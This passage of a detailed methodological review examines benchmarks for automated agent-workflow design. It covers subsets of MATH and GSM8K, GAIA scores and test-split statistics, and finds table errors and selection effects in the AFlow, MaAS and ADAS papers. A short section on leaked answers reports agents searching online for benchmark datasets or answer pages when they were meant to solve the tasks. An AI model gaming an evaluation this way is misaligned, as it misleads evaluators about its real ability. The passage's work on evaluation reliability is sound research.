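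| Algebra and intermediate algebra | 587 | 25.7 | 30.7 | 39.9 |

Writing a program added 13 points on the four chosen subjects and 5 on the other two. The subset therefore favours any design that can run code, though nobody seems to have chosen it for that reason. (*MathChat* left out geometry, the seventh subject, to match earlier work.)

The subset is also far harder than the full set. When OpenAI released GPT-4o-mini in 2024, it reported a score of 70.2 on MATH, about 20 points higher than plain calls to the model score in the workflow papers. Other papers use MATH-500, a sample of 500 test problems from all subjects and levels. "MATH" scores from model announcements and workflow papers are therefore not directly comparable.

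The papers use GSM8K more uniformly. AFlow reports using the full dataset but draws only on the 1,319 test problems, which the workflow papers divide between search and test. MaAS names SVAMP among its benchmarks in the introduction but reports MultiArith in its tables. It lists 150 search and 600 test problems for MultiArith, although the set usually has only 600 problems in total, so some search problems may also be in the test set.

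### What an agent structure can add

MultiArith leaves almost no room to improve on a plain model call. In the MaAS tests, a plain call to GPT-4o-mini scored 96.85%, or about 19 wrong answers in 600. Fourteen other designs, handcrafted and automated, scored between 96.0% and 97.8%. At this level, chance alone gives a 95% interval of about 1.4 points either way, so MultiArith can't rank those fourteen designs. MaAS reached 98.80%, about 12 more correct answers than the plain call.

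On the MATH subset the plain call scored 46.29, so there is plenty of room. The test is small, though, and with 486 problems the interval is about 4.4 points either way. MaAS's lead over the plain call, 5.5 points, is a little more than that. Its lead over AFlow is 0.5 points, or under three problems. (Testing two designs on the same problems narrows the uncertainty somewhat, but the papers do not report such paired comparisons.)

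Workflows try to use this room in three main ways, and each helps with a different kind of error.

Voting corrects slips that vary from one attempt to the next. Suppose a backbone gets a given problem right with probability *p* on each independent attempt. In the worst case, where all the wrong attempts agree, five samples and a majority vote succeed with probability

$$P = \sum_{k=3}^{5} \binom{5}{k} p^k (1-p)^{5-k}$$

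For *p* = 0.6 this is 0.68, and for *p* = 0.4 it is 0.32. Real results are somewhat better than the formula predicts, because two correct samples can be enough to win when the wrong answers differ from one another. If *p* is close to 0 or 1, the vote changes almost nothing, so voting helps only on problems that the backbone sometimes solves. GSM8K seems to have few such problems for GPT-4o-mini. In the first two papers in the table, voting added 0.1 points or less on GSM8K and between 1.6 and 1.8 points on the MATH subset.

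Checking is harder to get right, because a model that can't solve a problem often can't recognise a wrong solution to it either. In AFlow's tests, self-refinement scored below the plain call on both sets. Cobbe and colleagues had more success training a separate model, the verifier, on solutions labelled right or wrong. Using it to rank 100 candidate solutions per problem improved accuracy about as much as using a model 30 times bigger, but accuracy began to fall beyond 400 candidates, probably because a larger pool contains more wrong solutions that the verifier ranks highly. The critic in a typical workflow is the same backbone model with a different prompt and no training as a verifier.

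A code interpreter removes arithmetic slips, and sometimes it replaces a clever idea with brute force. For the problem with 1/12 above, one line is enough:

```python
sum(1 for a in range(13, 157) if 12 * a % (a - 12) == 0)   # 15
```

The backbone still had to work out that *a* lies between 13 and 156. *MathChat*'s analysis of GPT-4's failures makes the same distinction between a wrong plan, in which every step of the calculation may be correct, and a slip or program error in a sound plan. An interpreter helps with the second kind. It helps much less on precalculus, where plain GPT-4 solved 7.4% of the problems and MathChat 19.3%. Code can also hurt. On 37 problems the plain call succeeded and all three methods with Python failed, while the reverse happened on 98.

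The best workflow that AFlow found for MATH combines voting with an interpreter:

1. The executor writes a Python program and runs it, with up to three attempts if it crashes.
2. It writes a solution from the problem and the program's output.
3. It writes a detailed solution without the output, then two more.
4. A final call compares the four solutions and picks one.

This takes six to eight model calls per problem. None of these steps gives the backbone model a theorem or plan it lacks, and about 44% of the problems remained unsolved.

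### Wrong labels, memorised problems and changed wording

Cobbe and colleagues estimated from the agreement between their workers that under 2% of GSM8K's problems have serious errors. In the workflow papers' test split of 1,055 problems, 2% is 21 problems, while AFlow's lead over the plain call in its own paper is about eight problems. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, cleaned 15 benchmarks, including GSM8K, SVAMP and MultiArith. They ran a range of leading models, inspected every problem on which any model disagreed with the answer key, and corrected or removed the defective ones. They call the results platinum benchmarks. The strongest models still made mistakes on them, including on elementary word problems. On the original sets, such mistakes are hard to tell apart from errors in the key.

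Memorisation is the second worry. The *Autoformalization* paper notes that many MATH problems are available on a public website for contest mathematics, so any model trained on web text has probably seen some of them. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, tested for memorisation of GSM8K directly by commissioning GSM1k, about 1,200 new problems that people wrote without help from language models. They matched the new set to GSM8K on the share of problems that people solve, the number of steps and the size of the answers. Some models scored up to 8 points lower on GSM1k, and in several model families this happened at nearly every model size. The strongest models of the time, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, showed little or no drop. Models that assigned higher probability to the text of GSM8K's problems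 also tended to have larger drops, as one would expect from memorisation. The effect is therefore real but modest, and probably smaller for GPT-4o-mini than for some of the open models that workflow papers use.

To test how wording affects scores, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates in *GSM-Symbolic* and generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. Most models scored lower on the new versions than on the originals, and scores varied from one version to the next. They also added clauses that sound relevant but don't change the answer. One problem about counting kiwis mentions that five of them were smaller than average, and some models subtracted the five. Such clauses lowered the worst-affected model's score by about 65 points and that of o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, by about 17. SVAMP already included problems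 of this kind in 2021, and the best model's score rose by 6.9 points when Patel and colleagues left them out.

The AFlow and MaAS papers do not test for this sensitivity, so it is unclear whether automated designs reduce or increase it. A workflow that rewrites the problem before solving it could do harm. In round 14 of AFlow's GSM8K search, for example, the optimizer added a step that rephrased the problem. The step overemphasised details about discounts, and accuracy fell.

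### What replaced these sets

Since GPT-4o-mini came out, reasoning models, which are trained to write long chains of thought and correct themselves before answering, have left little room for improvement on MATH. In January 2025 DeepSeek reported 97.3% on MATH-500 for its open reasoning model R1. Such models also have no room to improve on GSM8K, apart from any errors in its answer key. Both benchmarks are still informative about small backbone models.

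AIME, the contest that supplied some of MATH's harder problems, was the next standard benchmark. Each paper has 15 questions with whole-number answers from 0 to 999, which are easy to extract from a model's output, and new papers appear every year, which limits memorisation. But there are only 30 questions a year, so each is worth more than three percentage points. AIME is also saturated. In December 2025, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 scored 100% on the 2025 questions without tools.

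The mathematics part of Humanity's Last Exam is harder than the older sets, and Jwalapuram and colleagues chose it as their current equivalent. They cite earlier work that classes GSM8K as unsuitable for evaluating agents because it tests static reasoning and doesn't require gathering information along the way. Google reported 37.5% on the whole exam for Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. After a year of rapid progress, there is probably much less room for improvement.

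Epoch AI's FrontierMath consists of unpublished problems, with the hardest in Tier 4. When Tier 4 launched in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it. In September 2026, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

Some researchers have moved on to unsolved problems. *ResearchMath-14K* (2026) collects about 14,000 problems from 1,138 documents. At the time of collection in the first half of the year, 8,313 were open and 1,171 counted as solved. GPT-5-mini compared 1,000 pairs of problems from this set and four other mathematics sets, and rated the new set about 400 Elo points harder (in chess, a 400-point gap gives the stronger player an expected score of about 91%). Most of these problems have no answer key, so a grader can't check the last number or the boxed answer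 against a reference. A search program that needs a score for every candidate design would need a proof checker or a reliable judge instead.

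## Tool use: what GAIA measures

GAIA grades a short final answer, as GSM8K and MATH do, but a language model can rarely reach that answer on its own because the facts it needs are on a web page, in a photograph or in a spreadsheet. The benchmark (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) contains 466 questions for "general AI assistants" that people find easy but time-consuming. Human annotators answered 92% correctly. GPT-4 reached about 15%, and only with plugins that the researchers picked by hand for each question.

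### How the benchmark works

Each question starts from a source that is likely to last, such as a Wikipedia page, a scientific paper or an attached file. Annotators had to make sure the answer appeared nowhere online in plain text and would not change over time. Two other people then independently answered each question. Of 623 drafts, 68% were unambiguous as written, and the team repaired or dropped the rest.

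Every system receives the same formatting instructions. The reply should end with a marked final answer, which is a number, a few words or a comma-separated list, without units or thousands separators unless the question asks for them. A program normalises this answer according to its type and compares it with the single reference answer. It gives no partial credit and ignores how the system reached the answer. The shared instructions make answer format less of a problem in GAIA than in MATH, where a search could gain points just by learning to put the answer in a box.

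The three levels depend roughly on how many steps and tools the annotator used. The table gives each level's definition, number of questions and scores from the 2023 paper. *Agent KB* (2025), a paper on sharing experience between agents, gives the public counts per level, and subtracting them from the totals gives the hidden counts.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | up to 5 | about 5 to 10 | any number |
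| Tools | none or one | several | any number |
| All questions (466) | 146 | 245 | 75 |
| Public validation set (165) | 53 | 86 | 26 |
| Hidden test set (301) | 93 | 159 | 49 |
| People, % correct | 93.9 | 91.8 | 87.3 |
| People, minutes per question | 6.8 | 10.5 | 17.7 |
| GPT-4, plain | 9.1 | 2.6 | 0 |
| GPT-4, hand-picked plugins | 30.3 | 9.7 | 0 |
| AutoGPT running on GPT-4 | 14.4 | 0.4 | 0 |

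Anyone can score a system on the validation set, because its answers are public. For the test set, researchers submit their system's answers to a leaderboard on Hugging Face and get back a percentage score for each level.

### One question from each level

The paper's example of a Level 1 question is how many people actually enrolled in a clinical trial of *H. pylori*, a stomach bacterium, in acne patients between January and May 2018, according to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) website. The annotator found the NIH site, searched it for the bacterium and acne, switched to the list of clinical trials, opened the matching one, checked its dates, opened the table view and read off 90. This took eight minutes and eight steps with a web browser. That is more steps than the Level 1 guideline allows, but Mialon and colleagues describe the level definitions as loose.

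The Level 2 example comes with a photograph of a pint of ice cream. The question is how far its butterfat content is above or below the US federal standard, as reported by Wikipedia in 2020. An agent has to read the label, calculate the fat as a percentage of the weight, find a 2020 version of the Wikipedia article and subtract the standard. The answer is +4.6, so with a standard of 10%, the fat content calculated from the label must be 14.6%. The year matters because the figure on Wikipedia might change later.

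The Level 3 example begins with NASA's Astronomy Picture of the Day for 21 January 2006, in which one of two astronauts looks much smaller than the other. The question asks which member of the smaller astronaut's NASA group had spent the least time in space by August 2023, leaving out those who never flew, and for how many minutes. The smaller figure is Pete Conrad, reflected in another astronaut's visor. Conrad belonged to NASA's second group, so the agent has to look up the flights of everyone in that group. Ed White flew once, on Gemini 4, for 97 hours and 56 minutes, and the reference answer is "White; 5876". An error in any of these steps gives a wrong final answer, and the grader can't tell a misread photograph from a slip in adding up hours. (As printed in the paper, the question also asks for a comma in the number, which the reference answer lacks. The grader's normalisation has to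 absorb such things.)

### Four things in one score

A GAIA score depends on the backbone, tools, prompts and structure of the agent system. Tools determine which GAIA questions a system can attempt, whereas they are a minor complication on HumanEval, where the only useful one is an interpreter. For example, a workflow with no web access cannot find out how many people enrolled in a trial through debate and voting, unless the backbone has memorised the figure.

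In GAIA's 2023 results, plugins more than tripled GPT-4's score at Level 1. AutoGPT, which also gave GPT-4 tools and let it choose among them, did worse at Level 2 than GPT-4 with no tools. Mialon and colleagues suspected that AutoGPT's prompts and generation settings were the cause.

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, June 2026) tested three agent designs on five models, with three attempts at each Level 1 and Level 2 validation question. The first design was a ReAct loop, the second was a team of a planner, an actor and a rater, and the third wrote a complete plan before executing it. On Level 2, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% with ReAct and 84% with the team, excluding attempts that hit a known software error. However, the ReAct agent had a web browser, while the other two had web search and a text editor, so the 28-point difference reflects tools as well as structure.

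The team and the plan-first design had identical tools, so differences in their scores are easier to attribute to prompts and structure. At Level 2, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 86.0% with the plan-first design and 75.2% with the team. At Level 1, GPT-5.5 scored about the same with both, 84.9% with the plan-first design and 84.3% with the team. Prompts and structure can therefore add about ten points on GAIA when tools are equal, but the gain depends on the backbone and the level.

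### MaAS's comparison

GAIA is the one tool-use benchmark in the MaAS paper. Zhang, Niu and colleagues report scores of 20.69 for MaAS, 8.00 for AFlow, 6.69 for ADAS and 4.65 for a plain call to GPT-4o-mini. TapeAgent, a handcrafted agent, scored 16.61, about twice AFlow's score. They attribute the low scores of ADAS and AFlow to the variety of the questions, because some need file reading and others need web search, and a single fixed workflow can't suit them all.

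Differences in tools may be another explanation. MaAS's ReAct operator has web search and an external knowledge base as well as an interpreter. The appendix names no tools for AFlow or ADAS, and AFlow's own operators can't search the web. The appendix also has no entry for AutoGPT, TapeAgent or Sibyl (another agent in the table), so their tools and backbones are unknown.

Missing web access probably accounts for more of the gap than the paper's explanation, which is that AFlow uses one fixed design for every question. TapeAgent and the winner of AgentSquare, an automated search over the modules of a single agent, also use one design for every question, and they scored 16.61 and 16.34. If a fixed design were the main handicap, both should have done about as badly as AFlow. Testing this would require repeating the AFlow and ADAS searches with the same search tool, browser and file reader as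 MaAS. The published 12.7-point gap between MaAS and AFlow can't count as a measure of the search method.

MaAS leads TapeAgent by about four points, or 12 questions. With about 300 questions, a score near 20% has a 95% confidence interval of about 4.6 points either way because of chance alone.

### Which questions are in the table?

The paper doesn't specify which questions these scores are based on, but the number of questions can be calculated for most of them. A score on 93 questions must be a multiple of 1/93, and percentages with two decimals are precise enough to identify the number of questions. GPT-4o-mini's 7.53% at Level 1 matches 7 correct answers out of 93, while the closest possible score on 53 questions is 7.55%, or 4 correct answers. The next table shows this check for eight of the eleven rows, with the total number of correct answers implied by the scores in the last column.

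| System | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Reported average | Correct answers implied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, plain | 7.53 | 4.40 | 0 | 4.65 | 7 + 7 + 0 = 14 of 301 (4.65) |
| AutoGPT | 13.21 | 0 | 3.85 | 4.85 | 7 + 0 + 1 = 8 of 165 (4.85) |
| TapeAgent | 23.66 | 14.47 | 10.20 | 16.61 | 22 + 23 + 5 = 50 of 301 (16.61) |
| GPTSwarm | 23.66 | 16.35 | 2.04 | 16.33 | 22 + 26 + 1 = 49 of 301 (16.28) |
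| AgentSquare | 22.58 | 15.72 | 6.25 | 16.34 | 21 + 25 + 3 = 49 of 300 (16.33) |
| ADAS | 13.98 | 4.40 | 0 | 6.69 | 13 + 7 + 0 = 20 of 301 (6.64) |
| AFlow | 10.75 | 8.81 | 4.08 | 8.00 | 10 + 14 + 2 = 26 of 301 (8.64) |
| MaAS | 25.91 | 22.01 | 6.25 | 20.69 | 24 + 35 + 3 = 62 of 300 (20.67) |

Nearly all the scores in the table are consistent with 93, 159 and 49 questions at Levels 1, 2 and 3, which are the counts in GAIA's hidden test set. AutoGPT's scores are consistent with 53, 86 and 26, the counts in the public validation set, so the table seems to combine results from two question sets.

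AutoGPT's row probably also has a different backbone. *Eliza* (2025), an agent framework paper, has another AutoGPT row, with 15.05% at Level 1 (14 of 93) and 0.63% at Level 2 (1 of 159). Adding these counts to those in the MaAS paper's AutoGPT row gives 21 of 146 (14.4%) and 1 of 245 (0.4%), which match the figures Mialon and colleagues published in 2023 for AutoGPT with GPT-4 on all 466 questions. At Level 3 the sums differ by one question. The MaAS row is therefore very likely the public part of that run, copied into a table whose first row is GPT-4o-mini. Its origin hardly affects the ranking, because AutoGPT's overall score is near 5% on either set.

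AFlow's three level scores imply an overall average of 8.64, so the reported 8.00 is about 0.6 points too low. An unweighted mean of the three levels doesn't give 8.00 either. MaAS's own score of 25.91 doesn't match any whole number of correct answers out of 93 and is probably a misprint for 25.81. The Level 3 scores of MaAS and AgentSquare fit 48 questions instead of 49, as do some older scores in *Eliza*. Mialon and colleagues reported 166 public and 300 hidden questions, so one question may have moved between the sets. None of these discrepancies matters much on its own.

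The split in the MaAS appendix is harder to reconcile with the scores. It lists 94 search questions and 372 test questions, which add up to all 466. But only 165 questions have public answers, and a random draw of 94 from the full set would include about 61 whose answers the researchers didn't have. The averages don't fit 372 questions either, since the plain model scores 4.65, while 17 correct answers would give 4.57 and 18 would give 4.84. The most charitable reading is that the search used 94 of the public questions, the final scores came from the leaderboard's hidden test set, and 372 is just 466 minus 94. The protocol would then be sound, and better protected against leaks than most GAIA results. But the paper doesn't confirm this or mention a leaderboard submission.

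### Where GAIA stands in 2026

The scores in the MaAS table are very low by current standards. In June 2026, the best entry on Hugging Face's *GAIA Leaderboard* scored 93.36% on the hidden test set, slightly above the human annotators' 92%. *CustomGPT.ai Reaches #1 on GAIA with a Provider-Agnostic Agent Harness* (2026), the announcement from the company behind the entry, reports 281 of 301 questions correct. Hugging Face has closed the leaderboard for the validation set because it was "no longer informative".

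Most papers still report validation scores, partly to stay comparable with earlier ones, as *Agent KB* explains. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard is therefore useful, because it runs the same agents on many models and publishes their costs and full logs. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) describes 21,730 runs over nine models and nine benchmarks, which cost about $40,000. By January 2026, the project's GAIA page, *GAIA Benchmark*, had results for its own HAL Generalist Agent and at least one other agent, very probably Open Deep Research, which Kapoor and colleagues list for GAIA. The table shows the backbones that allow a direct comparison. Each cell gives the accuracy on the 165 validation questions and the total cost of the run.

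| Backbone | HAL Generalist Agent | Other agent |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, high reasoning | 64.2% ($122) | 35.8% ($114) |
| o4-mini, low reasoning | 58.2% ($73) | 47.9% ($81) |
| o4-mini, high reasoning | 54.5% ($59) | 55.8% ($185) |
| DeepSeek V3 | 36.4% ($5) | 28.5% ($13) |

Changing the agent changed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score by 28 points, as much as the largest gap in Starace's test. With o4-mini on high reasoning, the agent that had scored lower with Claude scored slightly higher, but it cost three times as much to run. Both agents are general-purpose and hand-written, and they differ in tools as well as structure. Beating only one of them on one backbone is therefore weak evidence for an automated design.

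Later runs have scored higher. *Benchmark*, the project's page of repeated GAIA runs, listed 15 agents by June 2026, with accuracies from 12.9% to 79.2%. In October, *Agent Behavior as Code* (2026) cited 74.6% as the best result for a generalist agent on the leaderboard and reported 76.4% for its own agent. The same agent scored 59.5% on an augmented set of 378 tasks, so some of the 76.4% may depend on the specific questions in the original set.

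### Leaked answers and changing pages

Mialon and colleagues expected GAIA to decay as its answers entered training data and its web pages disappeared. The validation set is also vulnerable because an agent with web search can find its answers online. Kapoor and colleagues found agents on other benchmarks searching online for the benchmark's dataset instead of solving the task.

Dastidar (2026), in *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?*, a company's evaluation of its own agent, measured how often this might happen on GAIA. Among 803 stored runs on the validation set, 25 contained the address of a page derived from GAIA, usually in search results that the agent didn't open. Seven of these runs were in the reported score of 75.2%, and all seven had the correct answer. Counting them as failures lowers the score to 70.9%. That is a pessimistic bound, since an agent can see an address without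 using the answer, but the four-point drop is as large as many gaps between systems.

Dastidar also withdrew an earlier figure of 77.6%, because its Level 1 part had used the best of three attempts. With the best attempt from all runs, the score would have been 83.0%. *Agent KB* likewise reports both pass@1 and pass@3 on GAIA, so anyone comparing GAIA scores has to check how many attempts each allowed. Users on the dataset's forum have also disputed the reference answers to at least four questions, or 2.4% of the validation set.

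The hidden test set prevents this kind of lookup, but the web can still change between runs. If a page moves or a site starts to block automated visitors, a design that worked during the search may fail in the final test for reasons unrelated to its structure. Two designs tested a month apart may not have access to the same pages. This is a bigger problem for a search method than for a single evaluation, because the search compares scores from many rounds run at different times.

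### Gaia2 and BrowseComp-Plus

Gaia2, GAIA's successor, replaces the live web with a simulated environment of apps. Hugging Face's *Gaia2 and ARE* explains that GAIA's easiest levels had become too easy within two years, and that GAIA only required agents to read. In Gaia2 they must also act, for example when a request is ambiguous, a deadline approaches or a tool fails. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), a collection of benchmarks in a common format, lists 800 public scenarios in five categories: execution, search, adaptability, time and ambiguity. A checker compares the agent's sequence of actions with a reference sequence. Because the environment supplies the apps, every system can have the same tools, which makes differences between designs easier to interpret than on GAIA.

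Agents also still had room to improve in September 2026. In *SCLATE* (2026), a test platform for agents that keep learning, Claude Sonnet 5 running in Claude Code scored 92.5% on search and 81.9% on execution, but only 37.5% on adaptability and 28.1% on time. Its mean was 62.8%. Its highest score was on search, the category closest to the original GAIA.

BrowseComp-Plus, like part of GAIA, tests how well an agent finds information, but it replaces the live web with a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents. Its questions come from BrowseComp, an OpenAI benchmark of facts that are hard to find but easy to check. Every design searches the same documents and can use the same search engine, and a researcher who repeats the test a year later will have the same pages. The collection can also leave out copies of the benchmark's answers. The backbone may still have memorised some answers in training,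 and a plain call to it without search would help to detect this.

In the re-test by Jwalapuram and colleagues, automated designs did no better than self-consistency on BrowseComp-Plus. But the benchmark is narrower than GAIA. It has no photographs or spreadsheets, so a good score on it is little evidence of how well a design handles files and images.

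## Choosing a design on some problems and scoring it on others

A high search score reflects both good design and luck, so researchers report the selected design's score on a separate test split. A larger search split reduces the effect of luck on the choice, and a larger test split lets researchers detect smaller gains.

### What leaks without a search split

If a search ran on the test problems, their answers could end up in the design. For example, AFlow's optimizer could turn the correct answers in its logs into a prompt hint that fits only those problems and wouldn't help on a separate test split.

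Test problems can also leak in a subtler way, without revealing any answers. If someone tries twenty designs on the same problems and reports the highest score, that score reflects luck as well as the quality of the design.

Test data can also influence the choice of settings. Zhang, Niu and colleagues gave the MaAS controller four layers because pass@1 rose from 89.5 with two layers to 92.8 with four, and more layers added little. The four-layer score matches their HumanEval test score of 92.85, so they probably compared the settings on the test split. The bias from choosing among a few settings is small, but it favours MaAS over baselines that ran with their default settings.

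### The splits in use

AFlow draws its search split at random with a fixed seed, and the MaAS paper reports the resulting sizes. The next table shows these sizes and the splits from the ADAS paper and the 2026 re-test by Jwalapuram and colleagues. GPQA is a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, and MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Used by | Benchmark | Search problems | Test problems | Value of one search problem, in points |
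|---|---|---|---|---|
| AFlow, MaAS | HumanEval | 33 | 131 | 3.0 |
| AFlow, MaAS | MBPP | 86 | 341 | 1.2 |
| AFlow, MaAS | GSM8K | 264 | 1,055 | 0.4 |
| AFlow, MaAS | MATH subset | 119 | 486 | 0.8 |
| ADAS | ARC | 20 | 60 | 5.0 |
| ADAS | GPQA | 32 | 166 | 3.1 |
| ADAS | DROP, MGSM, MMLU | 128 each | 800 each | 0.8 |
| Re-test of 2026 | GPQA, Humanity's Last Exam (mathematics), SWE-bench Lite, BrowseComp-Plus | 32 each | 166 to 268 | 3.1 |

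The MaAS appendix lists 341 training problems and 86 test problems for MBPP. These numbers are almost certainly swapped, because the appendix text gives a training-to-test ratio of one to four and every other row follows it. If the row were correct as printed, the 95% interval around MaAS's MBPP score would be about 8 points either way instead of 4.

### The best of twenty equal designs

Suppose a search tries 20 equally good designs. Each would solve 88% of all possible problems, about the rate of a plain call to GPT-4o-mini on HumanEval. The search scores each design once on 33 problems, and the designs' errors are independent. How high is the best score likely to be?

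A single design solves 29 of the 33 on average. Let *F*(*k*) be the chance that it solves *k* or fewer, which comes from the binomial distribution. The best of the 20 solves *k* or fewer only if all 20 do, and the chance of that is *F*(*k*)<sup>20</sup>. The average of a count between 0 and 33 equals the sum, over every *k* from 0 to 32, of the chance that the count exceeds *k*. The average for the best design is therefore

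$$E[\text{best}] = \sum_{k=0}^{32}\left(1 - F(k)^{20}\right) = 33 - \sum_{k=0}^{32} F(k)^{20}$$

Only the last three terms of the final sum matter:

| *k* | One design solves *k* or fewer | All 20 designs do |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.775 | 0.006 |
| 31 | 0.919 | 0.185 |
| 32 | 0.985 | 0.743 |

They add up to 0.93, so the best design solves 32.07 of the 33 problems on average, or 97%. The chance that at least one design gets all 33 right is one in four. On the 131 test problems, the winner averages 88%, so a researcher who reported the search score would be claiming a false gain of nine points.

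Real candidates differ in quality, so part of a winner's lead is usually genuine. The calculation gives how much the top score can rise when the search has produced no real improvement.

### Shared problems, repeated runs and larger splits

The calculation above treats each design's luck on each problem as independent. In a real search, all candidates face the same 33 problems. If these happen to be easy, every score goes up and the ranking stays the same, so only luck that differs between designs can produce a false winner.

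To see how much this helps, suppose the backbone always solves 25 of the 33 problems and solves each of the other 8 half the time. The average is still 88%, but equal designs now differ only by luck on those 8 problems. Averaging several runs reduces this luck further, and a larger split reduces luck from every source. The next table gives the average score of the best of 20 equal designs in each case.

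| How the search scores each design | Average score of the best design |
|---|---|
| 33 problems, one run, independent errors | 97% |
| 33 shared problems, 8 of them uncertain, one run | 96% |
| The same problems, average of five runs | 91% |
| 264 problems (the GSM8K split), one run, independent errors | 92% |

AFlow scores every workflow five times, as in the third row, but only on the problems where the blank workflow's scores vary most. In the example, it would keep the 8 uncertain problems and drop the 25 that every design solves. Five runs would then take 40 executions instead of 165, and the comparison between designs would stay the same.

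The filter selects problems by how the blank workflow does on them, so it can hide the effects of a new step. It drops problems that the blank workflow always fails, even though a Python interpreter might always solve some of them. It also drops problems that the blank workflow always solves, so the search score would not fall if a new step broke them. Scores on the filtered problems are not comparable with test scores.

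It is unclear how often the filter removed anything. The MATH search scores that Zhang, Xiang and colleagues report are fractions of 595, which is five runs of 119 problems. Round 3, for example, scored 314 out of 595. The logged scores therefore cover the whole MATH search split.

The MATH log also shows little sign of a selection effect. The best workflow scored 55.1 on the search problems, in round 5, and AFlow scored 56.2 on the test split. The effect is kept small because GPT-4o-mini ran at temperature 0, so its answers changed little between runs, and because all the workflows shared the same 119 problems. The effect could be larger on HumanEval, which has 33 search problems, but the paper doesn't report search scores for that benchmark.

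### When the test split does the choosing

On ARC, Hu and colleagues scored every agent the search had found on the 60 test puzzles. For their experiments with other language models, they took the three agents with the best test accuracy. According to Jwalapuram and colleagues, Hu's team confirmed in correspondence that it had evaluated all candidates on the test set and reported the highest score. The 60 puzzles therefore served partly to select agents.

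How much this matters depends on the benchmark. The next table compares the lead of the best ADAS agent over the best handcrafted design with the lead that luck alone would produce. The luck estimate, in the last column, assumes that every agent in the search (25 on ARC and 30 elsewhere) was as good as the best handcrafted design and that graded answers were independent. All scores are from 2024, with GPT-3.5 as the backbone.

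| Benchmark | Best handcrafted design | Best ADAS agent | Lead | Lead from luck alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MGSM | 39.0 | 53.4 | 14.4 | 3.5 |
| DROP | 65.8 | 79.4 | 13.6 | at most 3.4 |
| ARC | 8.0 | 13.7 | 5.7 | 3.1 |
| MMLU | 65.9 | 69.6 | 3.7 | 3.4 |
| GPQA | 31.6 | 34.6 | 3.0 | 3.3 |

The leads on MGSM and DROP are far too large for selection to explain. Selection could explain about half the lead on ARC, although the next two agents scored 13.3 and 12.7, so the result doesn't depend on one lucky agent. The leads on MMLU and GPQA are about what one would get by picking the best of 30 designs that are no better than the handcrafted one.

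Choosing agents by test accuracy affects the experiments with other models less, because a new model produces new answers. An agent that ranked high because of lucky answers from GPT-3.5 loses that advantage, though it keeps any advantage from puzzles that happen to suit it.

The re-test ran ADAS again on GPQA with GPT-5, this time with 32 search questions and several random seeds. Accuracy on the search questions often peaked early and then fell or levelled off, whereas in the original ARC experiment later rounds kept producing better agents. Jwalapuram and colleagues suspect that the original pattern came from selection on the test set, and they call the gains in their own runs "lucky" iterations.

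Chance could easily produce an early peak. If all the designs in a search are equally good, the highest score is as likely to come in round 2 as in round 25. With 32 questions and an accuracy near 85%, a design's score has a standard deviation of about 6 points across independent draws of questions and answers, which is more than most real improvements. The test scores support this explanation, since the ADAS designs averaged 85.2 on the 166 test questions and a single chain-of-thought call averaged 87.1.

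### Four problems out of 131

A separate test split removes the selection effect, but the test score still depends on which problems are in the split. On HumanEval, AFlow's 94.7 is 124 problems out of 131, self-consistency's 91.6 is 120, and the plain call's 87.0 is 114. (These are averages of three runs.) For two designs with scores *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> on *n* problems each, the usual 95% interval for the difference is

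$$(p_1 - p_2) \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n} + \frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

AFlow's lead over self-consistency is 3.1 points, and the interval runs from −3.1 to 9.2. The same formula gives these results for AFlow's four code and mathematics benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Test problems | AFlow's lead over self-consistency | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 131 | 3.1 | −3.1 to 9.2 |
| MBPP | 341 | 9.8 | 3.7 to 15.9 |
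| GSM8K | 1,055 | 0.8 | −1.4 to 3.0 |
| MATH subset | 486 | 5.8 | −0.5 to 12.1 |

Only the MBPP interval excludes zero, and that is the benchmark on which AFlow's workflow could run one of the grading tests.

These intervals are wider than necessary because the formula treats the two designs as if they had been tested on different problems. A paired test accounts for the problems being the same. It uses only the problems that one design solves and the other fails, since the rest give no evidence about which design is better. If the designs are equally good, each of these problems is equally likely to have been solved by either one.

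A four-problem lead is most convincing if there were exactly four disagreements and AFlow won all of them. Even then, *p* = 0.125, which is the chance that four coin flips all land the same way, 2 × (1/2)<sup>4</sup>, and is above the usual 0.05 threshold. If AFlow won six problems and lost two, *p* rises to 0.29. At that rate of disagreement, the same lead in percentage points would need about 330 problems to reach 0.05, twice as many as HumanEval has.

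Five disagreements, all in one direction, give a p-value of 0.063, and six give 0.031. A lead of fewer than six problems, or 4.6 points, therefore cannot pass the test on this split, whatever the total number of disagreements.

The ten-problem lead over the plain call is much firmer. If AFlow solved every problem that the plain call solved, *p* is 0.002. The result would still be significant if AFlow had failed five problems that the plain call solved and solved fifteen that the plain call failed (*p* = 0.041). So the HumanEval evidence supports the claim that AFlow's workflow beats a plain call to GPT-4o-mini, but it doesn't establish that the workflow beats five samples and a vote. Publishing which problems each design solved would settle such questions more precisely, without any new runs.

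### What the published error bars cover

A reported score would change if the researchers drew different test problems, ran the backbone on the same problems again, or repeated the search. Published error bars differ in which of these sources of variation they cover.

Hu and colleagues give 95% bootstrap intervals, which they compute by redrawing the graded answers at random many times, with repeats allowed, and measuring how much the score varies. On MGSM, where each agent answered each of the 800 questions once, the interval of 3.5 points either way reflects both the choice of questions and the randomness of the answers.

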